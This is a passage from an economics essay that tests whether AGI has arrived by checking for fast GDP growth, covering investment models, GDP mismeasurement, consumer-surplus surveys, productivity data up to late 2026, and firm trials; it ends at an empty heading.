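The main reason is investment. In GATE, the best amount to spend on AI in 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, about 50 times the 500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, then one of the largest projects. The potential return is also huge, because workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they consider the model's forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Because the model's investment figure is so far from actual investment, its forecast of the resulting growth deserves little trust. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that nobody should be very confident either way.

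In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer future growth from how much firms invest in AI. They estimate a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, and long-run growth averaging about 7 per cent a year across the possible outcomes. The 2030 range includes both the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario and its extreme one. It also reflects what investors hope for, and they may be wrong.

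Another argument for explosive growth is historical. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth probably sped up when people took up farming, and again with industry, so another acceleration would fit the pattern. Poor countries have also often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with rich ones, which shows that a country can build factories, roads and houses fast enough to grow at that rate. But those countries could copy existing technology, and a rich country would have to invent its own. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent once AI can do most tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 per cent.

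The optimists' case is weakest for physical work. Most jobs require some physical work, and Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* observes that people who predict explosive growth seldom explain in detail how smarter software would automate those jobs. The usual answer is that AI would quickly design better robots, which assumes that progress in robotics depends mainly on more intelligence rather than more time spent experimenting with real machines.

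Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that their disagreement comes more from their prior beliefs than from their views on AI. Someone who starts from two centuries of modest growth in rich countries needs much stronger evidence to expect 15 per cent growth than someone who starts from the whole of human history.

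### How quickly each kind of AGI would have to spread

The weak-links formula gives a rough idea of which kinds of AGI would pass a test of 10 per cent growth. A drop-in remote worker could at most take over the jobs that people can do from home, which account for about 46 per cent of American wages. An AI that did everything in the Anthropic Institute's cognitive occupations would take over about 62 per cent of work, though it would need a body for some of it, because those occupations include nursing and teaching. The table shows the extra growth in percentage points a year, assuming that this work becomes free, that displaced workers all find other jobs, and that research doesn't speed up.

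| Work that becomes free | Years to spread | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs | 10 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Remote jobs | 20 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Remote jobs | 35 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Cognitive occupations | 10 | 10.3 | 21.6 |
| Cognitive occupations | 20 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Cognitive occupations | 35 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

A rich country that already grows at 2 per cent a year needs about 8 more percentage points of growth to pass the test. If tasks are combined in fixed proportions, an AI that replaced every remote worker would add that much only if it spread within about 8 years. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would have to spread within about 16 years. The broader AI would have about 13 years in the first case and 25 in the second. Neither AI would pass the test if it took 35 years to spread.

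Slow adoption would therefore spread the gains over so many years that growth might never reach 10 per cent, even after machines had taken over most work. Someone who allowed AGI 35 years to spread before applying the growth test could see growth peak at 5 per cent and wrongly conclude that AGI had never existed. Growth could still reach 10 per cent, but only if research sped up greatly or machines could build and replace themselves cheaply.

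## Whether GDP would record the gains

The growth test's third premise is that a rise in output would appear in the GDP figures. If it doesn't, the test can go wrong even when firms everywhere use AI and output has risen. Moll and Imas doubt that growth of 10 per cent is coming soon, and they warn separately that GDP may not fully reflect what people gain from AI. One reason is that AI can make a service so cheap that hardly any money changes hands.

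### A 500-dollar contract for one dollar

Suppose a town has a GDP of 10 million dollars, and 500,000 of that comes from lawyers who write 1,000 standard contracts a year at 500 dollars each. Then an AI starts writing the same contracts for 1 dollar each. The buyers save 499,000 dollars a year. If they spend it on other work that the lawyers now do, the town's GDP in current dollars is still 10 million.

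The town is nevertheless producing more, because it has as many contracts as before plus 499,000 dollars' worth of something else. Real GDP rises only if the statisticians treat the AI's contract as the same product as the lawyer's. They then record a 99.8 per cent fall in its price, still count the contracts as 500,000 dollars at the first year's prices, and report real growth of 5 per cent. If they treat the AI's contract as a separate product, they have no earlier price to compare it with, so they count it at 1 dollar and report no real growth.

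| | Lawyers find other work | Lawyers find no other work |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in current dollars | No change | −5% |
| Real GDP, if the contracts count as the same product | +5% | No change |
| Real GDP, if they count as separate products | No change | −5% |
| Measured prices, if the same product | −5% | −5% |
| Measured prices, if separate products | No change | No change |
| Buyers' gain | 499,000 dollars | 499,000 dollars |

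If the lawyers find no other work, they lose as much income as the buyers save, so a figure showing no change in real GDP is about right. A figure showing a 5 per cent fall is wrong because the town has as many contracts as before.

GDP can fall even when consumers gain, and something like this happened with cameras. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who used to buy a phone and a digital camera and now buy only a smartphone, for the price of the old phone. If statisticians miss the improvement in the phone, GDP falls by the price of the camera, even though buyers gain that same amount. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016, while the number of photos people took each year rose about sevenfold between 2010 and 2017.

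The problem is much older than computers. In her Bennett School of Public Policy essay, Diane Coyle writes that a scribe needed about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript, and that printers were producing millions of books a year within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press. A statistician who treated manuscripts and printed books as separate products would have recorded the decline of one small trade and the growth of another.

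Statisticians can also overstate a gain. At 1 dollar a contract, the AI will attract people who would never have paid a lawyer. Suppose 1,000 of them buy one contract each and would have paid at most 101 dollars for it. Together they gain 100,000 dollars, but at the first year's price of 500 dollars, their contracts add 500,000 dollars to real GDP. Using more recent prices reduces this error.

### Quality, free services and unpaid work

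The AI's contract may not be as good as the lawyer's, since nobody explains it to the client or answers for mistakes in it. If statisticians judged it to be worth three-fifths as much, real growth in the town would be 3 per cent instead of 5. To judge this, they often compare many versions of a product and estimate how much each feature adds to the price. Statisticians began doing this for smartphones in 2011 in Britain and in 2018 in the United States, but the method works badly when the features keep changing. For example, a chatbot subscription can stay at 20 dollars a month for years while the developer replaces the model behind it several times.

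Failing to measure improvements in AI models distorts GDP less when the customer is a firm. If an insurer uses a better model to handle more claims, GDP includes the extra insurance, whatever price index statisticians use for the model. They would miss the gain only if they also measured insurance badly.

Free services add nothing directly to GDP, however much people use them. Advertising pays for many of them, but ad revenue depends on how much attention a service attracts rather than how much it benefits its users. People also use AI to do things they used to pay for. Someone who prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of hiring an accountant has produced something without selling it, like someone who cooks dinner at home. Statisticians deliberately leave such work out of GDP because it measures production for the market.

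Gains in government are harder to record because much of its output has no market price, so American statisticians largely value it by what it costs. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' explanation that this method implicitly assumes almost no productivity growth. If a tax office used AI to answer twice as many letters with the same staff, GDP would stay the same. If it answered the same number with half the staff, GDP would fall. Government, non-profit organisations, households and farms together account for about a quarter of American GDP, so AI could do a great deal of useful work there without raising measured growth.

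### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists call the buyer's gain *consumer surplus*, which is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for a product and its price. They can estimate this surplus for a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the service. GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds such estimates to ordinary GDP.

To estimate what Facebook is worth to its users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each of 2,885 American users a sum between 1 and 1,000 dollars to give it up for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choices of one participant in every 200 and checked whether those who took the money stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted about 42 dollars. Over 12 months and 202 million users, that comes to 102 billion dollars a year, or about half a per cent of American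 GDP in 2017. Including Facebook's value to users in GDP would have raised annual growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, depending on the method.

Improvements in smartphones would have added much more, about 0.63 points a year. That figure is based on how much people in a Dutch university laboratory wanted to be paid to give up their phone's camera for a month, so it is a rough estimate for the American economy.

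Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American chatbot users a similar question in July 2025 and March 2026. Each person considered a single offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a total from a third survey.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
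| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 | Slightly lower than in March |
| Median value per user, per month | About $3 | About $11 | Not given |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million | More than in March |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

These totals are far larger than what consumers pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 97 billion dollars in consumer surplus for 2024, compared with about 7 billion in American revenue for the main developers. On those figures, users received about 93 per cent of the total benefit.

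The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12 per cent refused to give it up even for 500 dollars. If every user had valued AI at the median, the total would have been only 16 billion dollars a year. Unlike those in the Facebook experiment, the choices were hypothetical, and people may ask for more when no money is at stake. But the estimate could also be too low, because the calculation caps each valuation at 500 dollars and respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other products.

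GDP already includes some of this value. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and freelance designers might refuse 300 dollars to give up AI because it helps them earn more than that from clients. Adding the whole surplus to GDP would count part of their output twice.

Even if the estimate of the surplus is accurate, it is too small to account for explosive growth missing from GDP. The surplus rose by 67 billion dollars in the year to July 2026, about 0.2 per cent of an economy of roughly 30 trillion. If GDP had missed 8 percentage points of growth, the surplus would have had to rise by 2.4 trillion dollars, or more than 11,000 dollars for every American aged 18 to 64, and by even more the following year.

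### Syverson's test of mismeasurement

Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and social networks. American output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 per cent from 2005 to 2015, as these products were spreading. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion because statisticians were missing the value of digital products.

Syverson calculated how much output GDP statistics would have had to miss to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. If productivity growth had not slowed, American GDP in the third quarter of 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion a year higher, or $8,400 per person. The figure was $3 trillion or more in the journal version of the article (Syverson 2017). In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018), he put it at $4 trillion.

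He then looked for signs of the missing output in four places:

1. **Other countries.** Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries, and the slowdown was no larger where more homes had broadband or where digital industries made up more of the economy.
2. **Consumer surplus.** Most estimates of the value of internet access came to less than 5 per cent of the missing 2.7 trillion dollars. The largest valued all leisure time at the average wage after tax, and still came to less than a third.
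3. **Digital industries.** Their measured output had grown by about 545 billion dollars since 2004. To account for the gap, they would have had to create five times as much again without anyone recording it, and their output per worker would have risen by 363 per cent in 11 years.
4. **Incomes.** If firms were paying people to make things that they then gave away, total income should exceed total spending. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it came from high profits rather than pay.

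Syverson acknowledges that no single test settles the question. A country's broadband coverage, for example, is a crude measure of how much its people gain from digital products. But the tests use different kinds of evidence, and they all suggest that most of the slowdown was real.

The slowdown was 1.5 percentage points a year. If true growth were 10 per cent a year and the published figure were 2, the error would be 8 percentage points, more than five times as large. After 11 years, true output would be 2.3 times the official figure, so the statistics would omit more than half of that year's output.

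### The productivity J-curve

Syverson takes a different kind of mismeasurement, the productivity J-curve, more seriously. It can appear while firms reorganise for a new technology. This reorganisation is a form of investment, but national accounts mostly omit it because the firm has bought nothing that statisticians recognise as an asset.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 10 million dollars of output a year. In the second year, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare the firm for AI, and measured output drops to 9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten have built something worth a million dollars. In the third year they return to their usual jobs, and the new system raises output to 10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 17 per cent, partly because the ten are again producing output that statisticians count.

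Plotted over time, the error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give a formula for it. Let *i* be hidden investment as a share of output, *k* the share of output that hidden assets earn, and *g* a growth rate. Then

$$\text{measured TFP growth} - \text{true TFP growth} = k\,g_K - i\,g_I$$

where *g*<sub>K</sub> is the growth of the stock of hidden assets and *g*<sub>I</sub> is the growth of hidden investment. Suppose both shares are 5 per cent. If hidden investment is growing by 30 per cent a year and the stock by 10, measured growth is one percentage point too low. If investment then levels off while the stock continues to grow by 10 per cent, measured growth is half a point too high. The error disappears once the two terms are equal.

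Economists infer the value of hidden assets from share prices because they cannot observe it directly. If investors value a company at far more than the cost of its buildings, machines and software, the difference may be the value of its training and methods. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed, because those figures omitted hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. If that gap opened over about 25 years, it amounts to 0.6 percentage points a year. In the paper's 2018 version, they found almost no error for research and development, because firms had invested in it steadily for decades.

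Official figures may understate productivity growth mainly in the United States. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, studied listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points when they counted software alone, and by up to 1.6 when they added research and organisational change. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues think firms there relied on American software and were reluctant to spend much on reorganising.

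All these estimates assume that investors value companies correctly. A bubble in technology shares or the profits of a monopoly would look like a lot of hidden investment. The international comparison also had to estimate each company's software from its industry's average, so the upper figure of 1.6 points is uncertain.

The J-curve can't hide very fast growth for long, because measured growth is too low only while hidden investment is rising quickly. Hidden investment would have to rise by at least 8 per cent of GDP to conceal 8 percentage points of growth in one year. After three such years it would have risen by about a quarter of GDP, and a large part of the workforce would be preparing for AI instead of producing anything that statisticians count. Once the preparations began to raise output, measured productivity growth would be too high, and a supporter of the growth test might overestimate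 progress.

### How much growth statisticians could miss

These estimates suggest that mismeasurement could hide about one percentage point of growth, perhaps two. Adding 0.2 points for chatbots, 0.6 for smartphones and 1.6 for hidden investment gives 2.4 points, which is a high estimate because the figures come from different periods and the last is a maximum. If statisticians missed that much, measured growth in an economy growing at 10 per cent would be about 7.6 per cent, still far above ordinary growth. But in an economy growing at 5 per cent, the lowest of Nadella's thresholds, measured growth would be about 2.6 per cent, which is ordinary for the United States. The third premise is therefore fairly safe in a test of 10 per cent growth, but much less safe in a test of 5 per cent.

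A believer in AGI could object that phones and chatbots replaced only a little paid work, while AGI could make a large part of it nearly free. Suppose that half of everything people buy became nearly free over ten years, and that the displaced workers produced other things of equal value. Output would rise by 50 per cent at the first year's prices and by 100 per cent at the last year's, which is 4 to 7 per cent a year. Statisticians would record none of this growth if they treated every cheap version as a separate product.

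In principle, then, mismeasurement could hide most of a boom, but only if statisticians missed nearly all of these enormous price falls for ten years, and they already adjust for quality in many products. Spending on half of what people used to buy would also almost vanish, and the people who used to produce it would move to new occupations. Anyone who blames slow growth on bad measurement should be able to find those changes in official spending and employment figures.

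## What growth and productivity figures show up to late 2026

The fourth premise of the growth test is that GDP figures show no enormous rise. It is the easiest premise to check, because governments publish the figures every quarter.

### Growth compared with Nadella's thresholds

American GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gets nearly the same rate, 4.4 per cent, by adding up the incomes people and firms earned from production, so the quarter was probably strong. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, puts average growth since 1947 at 3.1 per cent. The average since 2005 is about 2 per cent.

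The previous three quarters were much weaker, with annualised growth of 0.2, 2.1 and 2.2 per cent. Compounding all four quarters gives year-on-year growth of about 2.2 per cent, below the average since 1947 and close to the average since 2005.

Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the same year, slightly more than its average since 1947. It has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since the end of 2007, based on combining the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2007–19 and for the years since. Productivity is therefore growing faster than in the 2010s, but more slowly than from 1948 to 1973, when it grew by 2.9 per cent a year (Rogelberg, 2026).

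| Growth, in per cent | Latest | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, annualised (third quarter of 2026) | 4.3 | 3.1 since 1947 |
| US GDP, year on year | About 2.2 | About 2 since 2005 |
| US output per hour, year on year | 2.4 | 2.2 since 1947 |
| World GDP (2026 forecast) | 3.1 | 3.3 in 2008–17 |
| Advanced economies' GDP (2026 forecast) | 2.1 | 1.3 in 2008–17 |

The table uses the IMF's October forecasts. The United States produces a little over a third of the advanced economies' output, so its forecast growth of 2.3 per cent implies about 2 per cent for the other advanced economies. World growth is expected to be lower than in 2025, although AI has improved a great deal since then.

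Neither the world nor the group of rich countries is growing at anywhere near 10 per cent, and even America's best recent quarter fell short of 5 per cent. Taiwan passes the growth test's lower threshold, with forecast growth of 5.2 per cent, but it makes the advanced chips that other countries put in their data centres. Its growth is therefore evidence that people are building AI, but only weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

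### Growth from building AI

Building AI and using it can both raise GDP, but the growth test is about growth that comes from use. A country that built data centres and left them unused would still record growth while construction lasted. Rubinton and Patro (2026) wrote in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that economists were still debating AI's effect on productivity, while the investment boom was already affecting GDP.

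Spending on data centres counts towards GDP as investment, but it adds to growth only in years when it rises. Suppose a country with a GDP of 10,000 spends 100 of it on data centres, all built and equipped at home. If that spending doubles to 200 and everything else stays the same, GDP grows by 1 per cent. If it stays at 200 the year after, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

Most of the money is spent on equipment, much of it imported. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, so the two cancel out in GDP. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, point out that firms have to keep buying new generations of equipment to benefit from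 falling costs, so these imports may stay high for years.

The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so economists have to choose which spending to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, counts software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracts net imports of computers and parts. This measure includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. It leaves out the networking equipment in data centres, because the official category for that equipment also covers equipment for mobile phones and broadcasting.

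Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for the bank ING, using year-on-year growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

| Period | Source | AI's contribution before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
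|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 percentage points | 0.73 percentage points |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44 per cent of growth | 36 per cent of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Not given | About zero |

Part of the variation between quarters probably comes from timing. If servers arrive in December and a firm installs them in February, the imports count in one quarter and the investment in the next. GDP is unaffected because the servers count as inventories in the meantime, but these estimates leave inventories out. The average of Soto and colleagues' two quarterly figures, about 0.4 percentage points, is a better guide than either figure alone.

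Estimates for 2025 differed even more. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 per cent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

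Much of this disagreement comes from imports, which Furman's figure did not subtract. Expressing the contribution as a share of growth makes the disagreement look larger, because the share becomes large whenever growth is small. In March 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put annualised growth for the fourth quarter at 0.7 per cent. Soto and colleagues' 0.14 points would be a fifth of that. The bureau has since lowered its estimate to 0.2 per cent, which would make the same 0.14 points 70 per cent of growth.

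All of these figures are also accounting estimates, which don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the builders and electricians on AI projects would otherwise have worked on something else. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in some places can't find construction workers. If AI projects took those workers from other sites, the estimates in the table are too high.

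These figures could be too low if AI has made people richer. American households' financial assets rose by 33 trillion dollars between late 2022 and mid-2026. Knightley assumes that households spent 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to about 500 billion dollars over the period, or 0.44 per cent of GDP a year. But this calculation attributes the whole rise in assets to AI. Like data-centre spending, extra consumption also raises growth only while it is increasing.

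Price indexes also affect measured growth. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth in November, software accounted for much of the revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Firms hadn't necessarily spent more on software than the bureau first thought, but the same spending counts as more software when prices are lower.

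### Brynjolfsson's case for a productivity revival

If AI is already raising output, the effect should appear in productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that it already had. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes his main evidence: the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025 by about 403,000, while GDP had apparently grown at an annualised 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter.

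Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025. According to The Decoder, he compared this with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He thought firms had come through the early, costly part of the productivity J-curve and were starting to benefit.

The figure of 3.7 per cent for fourth-quarter GDP growth turned out to be far too high. Brynjolfsson was writing before the first official estimate, and the bureau now puts growth at 0.2 per cent. By March, official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.2 per cent, according to CME Group, compared with 3.0 per cent in 2024 and 2.0 per cent in 2023. Productivity growth had therefore slowed in the year he thought marked the take-off. The revision that removed 403,000 jobs was real but small. American payrolls have roughly 159 million jobs, so it raises output per worker by about a quarter of one per cent.

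A weaker version of his claim holds. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent over the previous twelve years, and the difference needs an explanation. But AI probably did not start the acceleration. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it from the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. Even in September 2023, only about 4 per cent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services.

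The business cycle probably explains some of the productivity growth. Productivity fell in 2022, after firms had hired quickly to keep up with demand, so part of the growth that followed was recovery. Firms can also meet a sudden rise in orders with the staff they have. In the third quarter of 2026, output in nonfarm business rose at an annualised 4.9 per cent while hours did not change. If firms later hire people to relieve their overworked staff, productivity growth will fall again.

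Changes in who is working can have the same effect. Suppose 90 workers each produce 60 dollars of output an hour, and another ten each produce 30 dollars. The average is 57 dollars. If five of the ten lose their jobs, the average rises 2.5 per cent, to 58.42 dollars, although no worker produces more an hour than before. Deportations and slow hiring of young people may have had some of this effect in 2025 and 2026, since both reduce the number of people in low-paid work.

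The investment boom also raises output per hour by giving workers more equipment. Total factor productivity would be a better measure of what firms gain from using AI, though it includes every other improvement too.

Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect more directly by sorting American industries into three groups according to how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were responsible, the most exposed industries should have pulled further ahead after 2022.

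The recent figure that best supports Brynjolfsson's side is for companies outside finance, whose output per hour rose by 5.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. These companies produce well over half of the output of nonfarm business, where productivity rose by only 2.4 per cent. Both figures can be right only if productivity in the rest of nonfarm business did very badly, so one of them may well be revised. Statisticians also estimate these companies' output largely from their incomes, which include profits, and their profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent over the year. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent.

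Other economists were more cautious in February. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation (Fortune, 2026). He was unsure whether a J-curve explained this. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, called the effect on productivity uncertain.

National figures may not settle the dispute for some time. The MIT Stone Center compares estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, which imply that AI adds between 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even the higher number is smaller than the difference in productivity growth between 2023 and 2024. AI may therefore already be raising productivity as much as these economists expected without anyone being able to detect it, though an effect of 8 percentage points would be obvious.

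### Firm surveys, payroll records and trials

Smaller studies can isolate the effect of AI much better than national statistics can. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

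Executives may not know what AI has done for their firms, since few of them measure it. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 750 American executives and found that the executives perceived larger gains than their firms' revenue and employment implied. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up, but the executives may also have been too optimistic.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's impression, and compared changes since ChatGPT's release between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent on either.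 Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many employers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show this relative fall.

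The Danish and American results are compatible, because a firm can use AI instead of hiring a junior programmer without changing the pay or hours of the programmers it already has. But the American study can't rule out other causes, because software companies also hired less when interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023.

Randomised trials are the best way to measure how AI affects a particular kind of work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Developers randomly given an AI assistant that suggests code completed 26 per cent more tasks than the others. The true gain could easily be much smaller or larger, because output varied so much between developers.

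METR ran a smaller trial in early 2025 and got the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains. The tools have improved greatly since, and when METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers were unwilling to do their tasks without AI. This suggests they now find it useful, but it also makes the gain harder to measure.

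### How large gains on tasks become small gains for a country

A 26 per cent gain in a trial is consistent with almost no change in national productivity. A developer who completes 26 per cent more tasks in the same time spends about 21 per cent less time on each. If writing code takes up a third of the developer's week, and meetings, planning and fixing old problems take up the rest, the saving is about 7 per cent of the week. If developers work a fifth of their firm's hours, the firm saves 1.4 per cent of its hours. If they work 1 per cent of the country's hours, the country saves 0.07 per cent.

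Even this saving may not raise output. Soto and colleagues observe that a gain on one task can disappear if another task is the bottleneck. When a senior engineer has to review every change to a program, faster coding only lengthens the queue for review. Workers may also use the time they save for longer breaks, which is good for them but doesn't add to GDP.

Some of a firm's gains from AI come at other firms' expense. If one advertising agency uses AI to win a client from another, its revenue rises and its rival's falls. Executives at the first agency would correctly report a benefit from AI, even though the country's output had not changed.

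The total across all occupations is still modest. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that Americans used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. If AI made each of those hours 50 per cent more productive, total output would be between 0.25 and 1.75 per cent higher. That gain could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but if it built up over several years, it would barely change the growth rate. The estimate predates the models of 2026, and both the hours and the gain per hour may have risen a lot since.

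### Employment and labour's share of income

In the United States, hours worked in nonfarm business rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Soto and colleagues described unemployment in July as moderate by historical standards. If growth were slow because AI had replaced a large part of the workforce and the displaced workers had found no other work, unemployment would be high or hours would have fallen sharply. Hiring has been weak, but people have not lost their jobs on anything like that scale.

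Knightley reports that unemployment among recent graduates aged 20 to 24 was 9.7 per cent in July, compared with 2.7 per cent for all graduates. Young people nearly always have higher unemployment than older people, so the gap alone is not evidence of an effect from AI. According to LinkedIn, entry-level hiring of graduates has fallen by 17 per cent since 2019, but ChatGPT was released three years after that, so some of the fall may have come before it.

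Employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, found that AI had been the most common reason given for announced cuts for five months in a row, and counted 112,713 cuts for that reason. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI are a small part of the total. Challenger also warns that the stated reasons are unreliable. A company might attribute layoffs to AI to please investors, or avoid mentioning AI because it might put off customers and job applicants.

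Labour's share of income has changed more noticeably. Workers in nonfarm business received 52.7 per cent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Their inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent over the year, while their output per hour rose 2.4 per cent. One would expect a fall like this if firms were replacing people with machines they owned or rented, and it could appear well before growth sped up.

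But the labour share has been declining since about 2000, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. High chip prices can also increase profits while the building boom lasts, whether or not anyone gets much use out of the chips.

Very capable AI need not lower labour's share of income. In the economy that only designs and constructs buildings, if design becomes free, the builders are the only people left to pay, so labour's share rises. It falls if machines can easily replace the remaining workers, or if the owners of the AI can charge far more than it costs to run. A record low is therefore a reason to check payroll records in particular occupations and firms for signs that machines are replacing workers.

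## AGI without fast growth, and fast growth without AGI

Growth in late 2026 is ordinary, as the fourth premise of the growth test requires. But this rules out AGI only if AGI always brings fast growth, and there are several ways it might not.

### AGI without fast growth

Suppose a developer builds a machine that can do any job a person can, but keeps it in a laboratory for safety tests. Nobody outside uses it, so GDP doesn't change. Something similar happened with Colossus, an electronic computer that British codebreakers used from 1944 and the government kept secret until the 1970s. Nobody could have learned that it existed from the national accounts of 1945.

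A law that bans firms from using AGI would have the same effect. If only one country passed such a law, growth might still speed up elsewhere, so the growth test could work on world figures. The test would fail if every large economy passed one.

AGI could also cost more to run than the people it could replace, so firms would wait for the cost to fall. Until then, AGI would exist under a definition based only on ability, but not under one that requires machines to be cheaper than people.

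Even cheap and legal AGI might not bring fast growth if computing power is scarce. Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In that model, growth eventually depends on how fast computing power expands. If it could expand by only 3 per cent a year, the economy would grow at about 3 per cent.

Finally, AGI might have come out only last month, before firms had time to adopt it.

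### Fast growth without AGI

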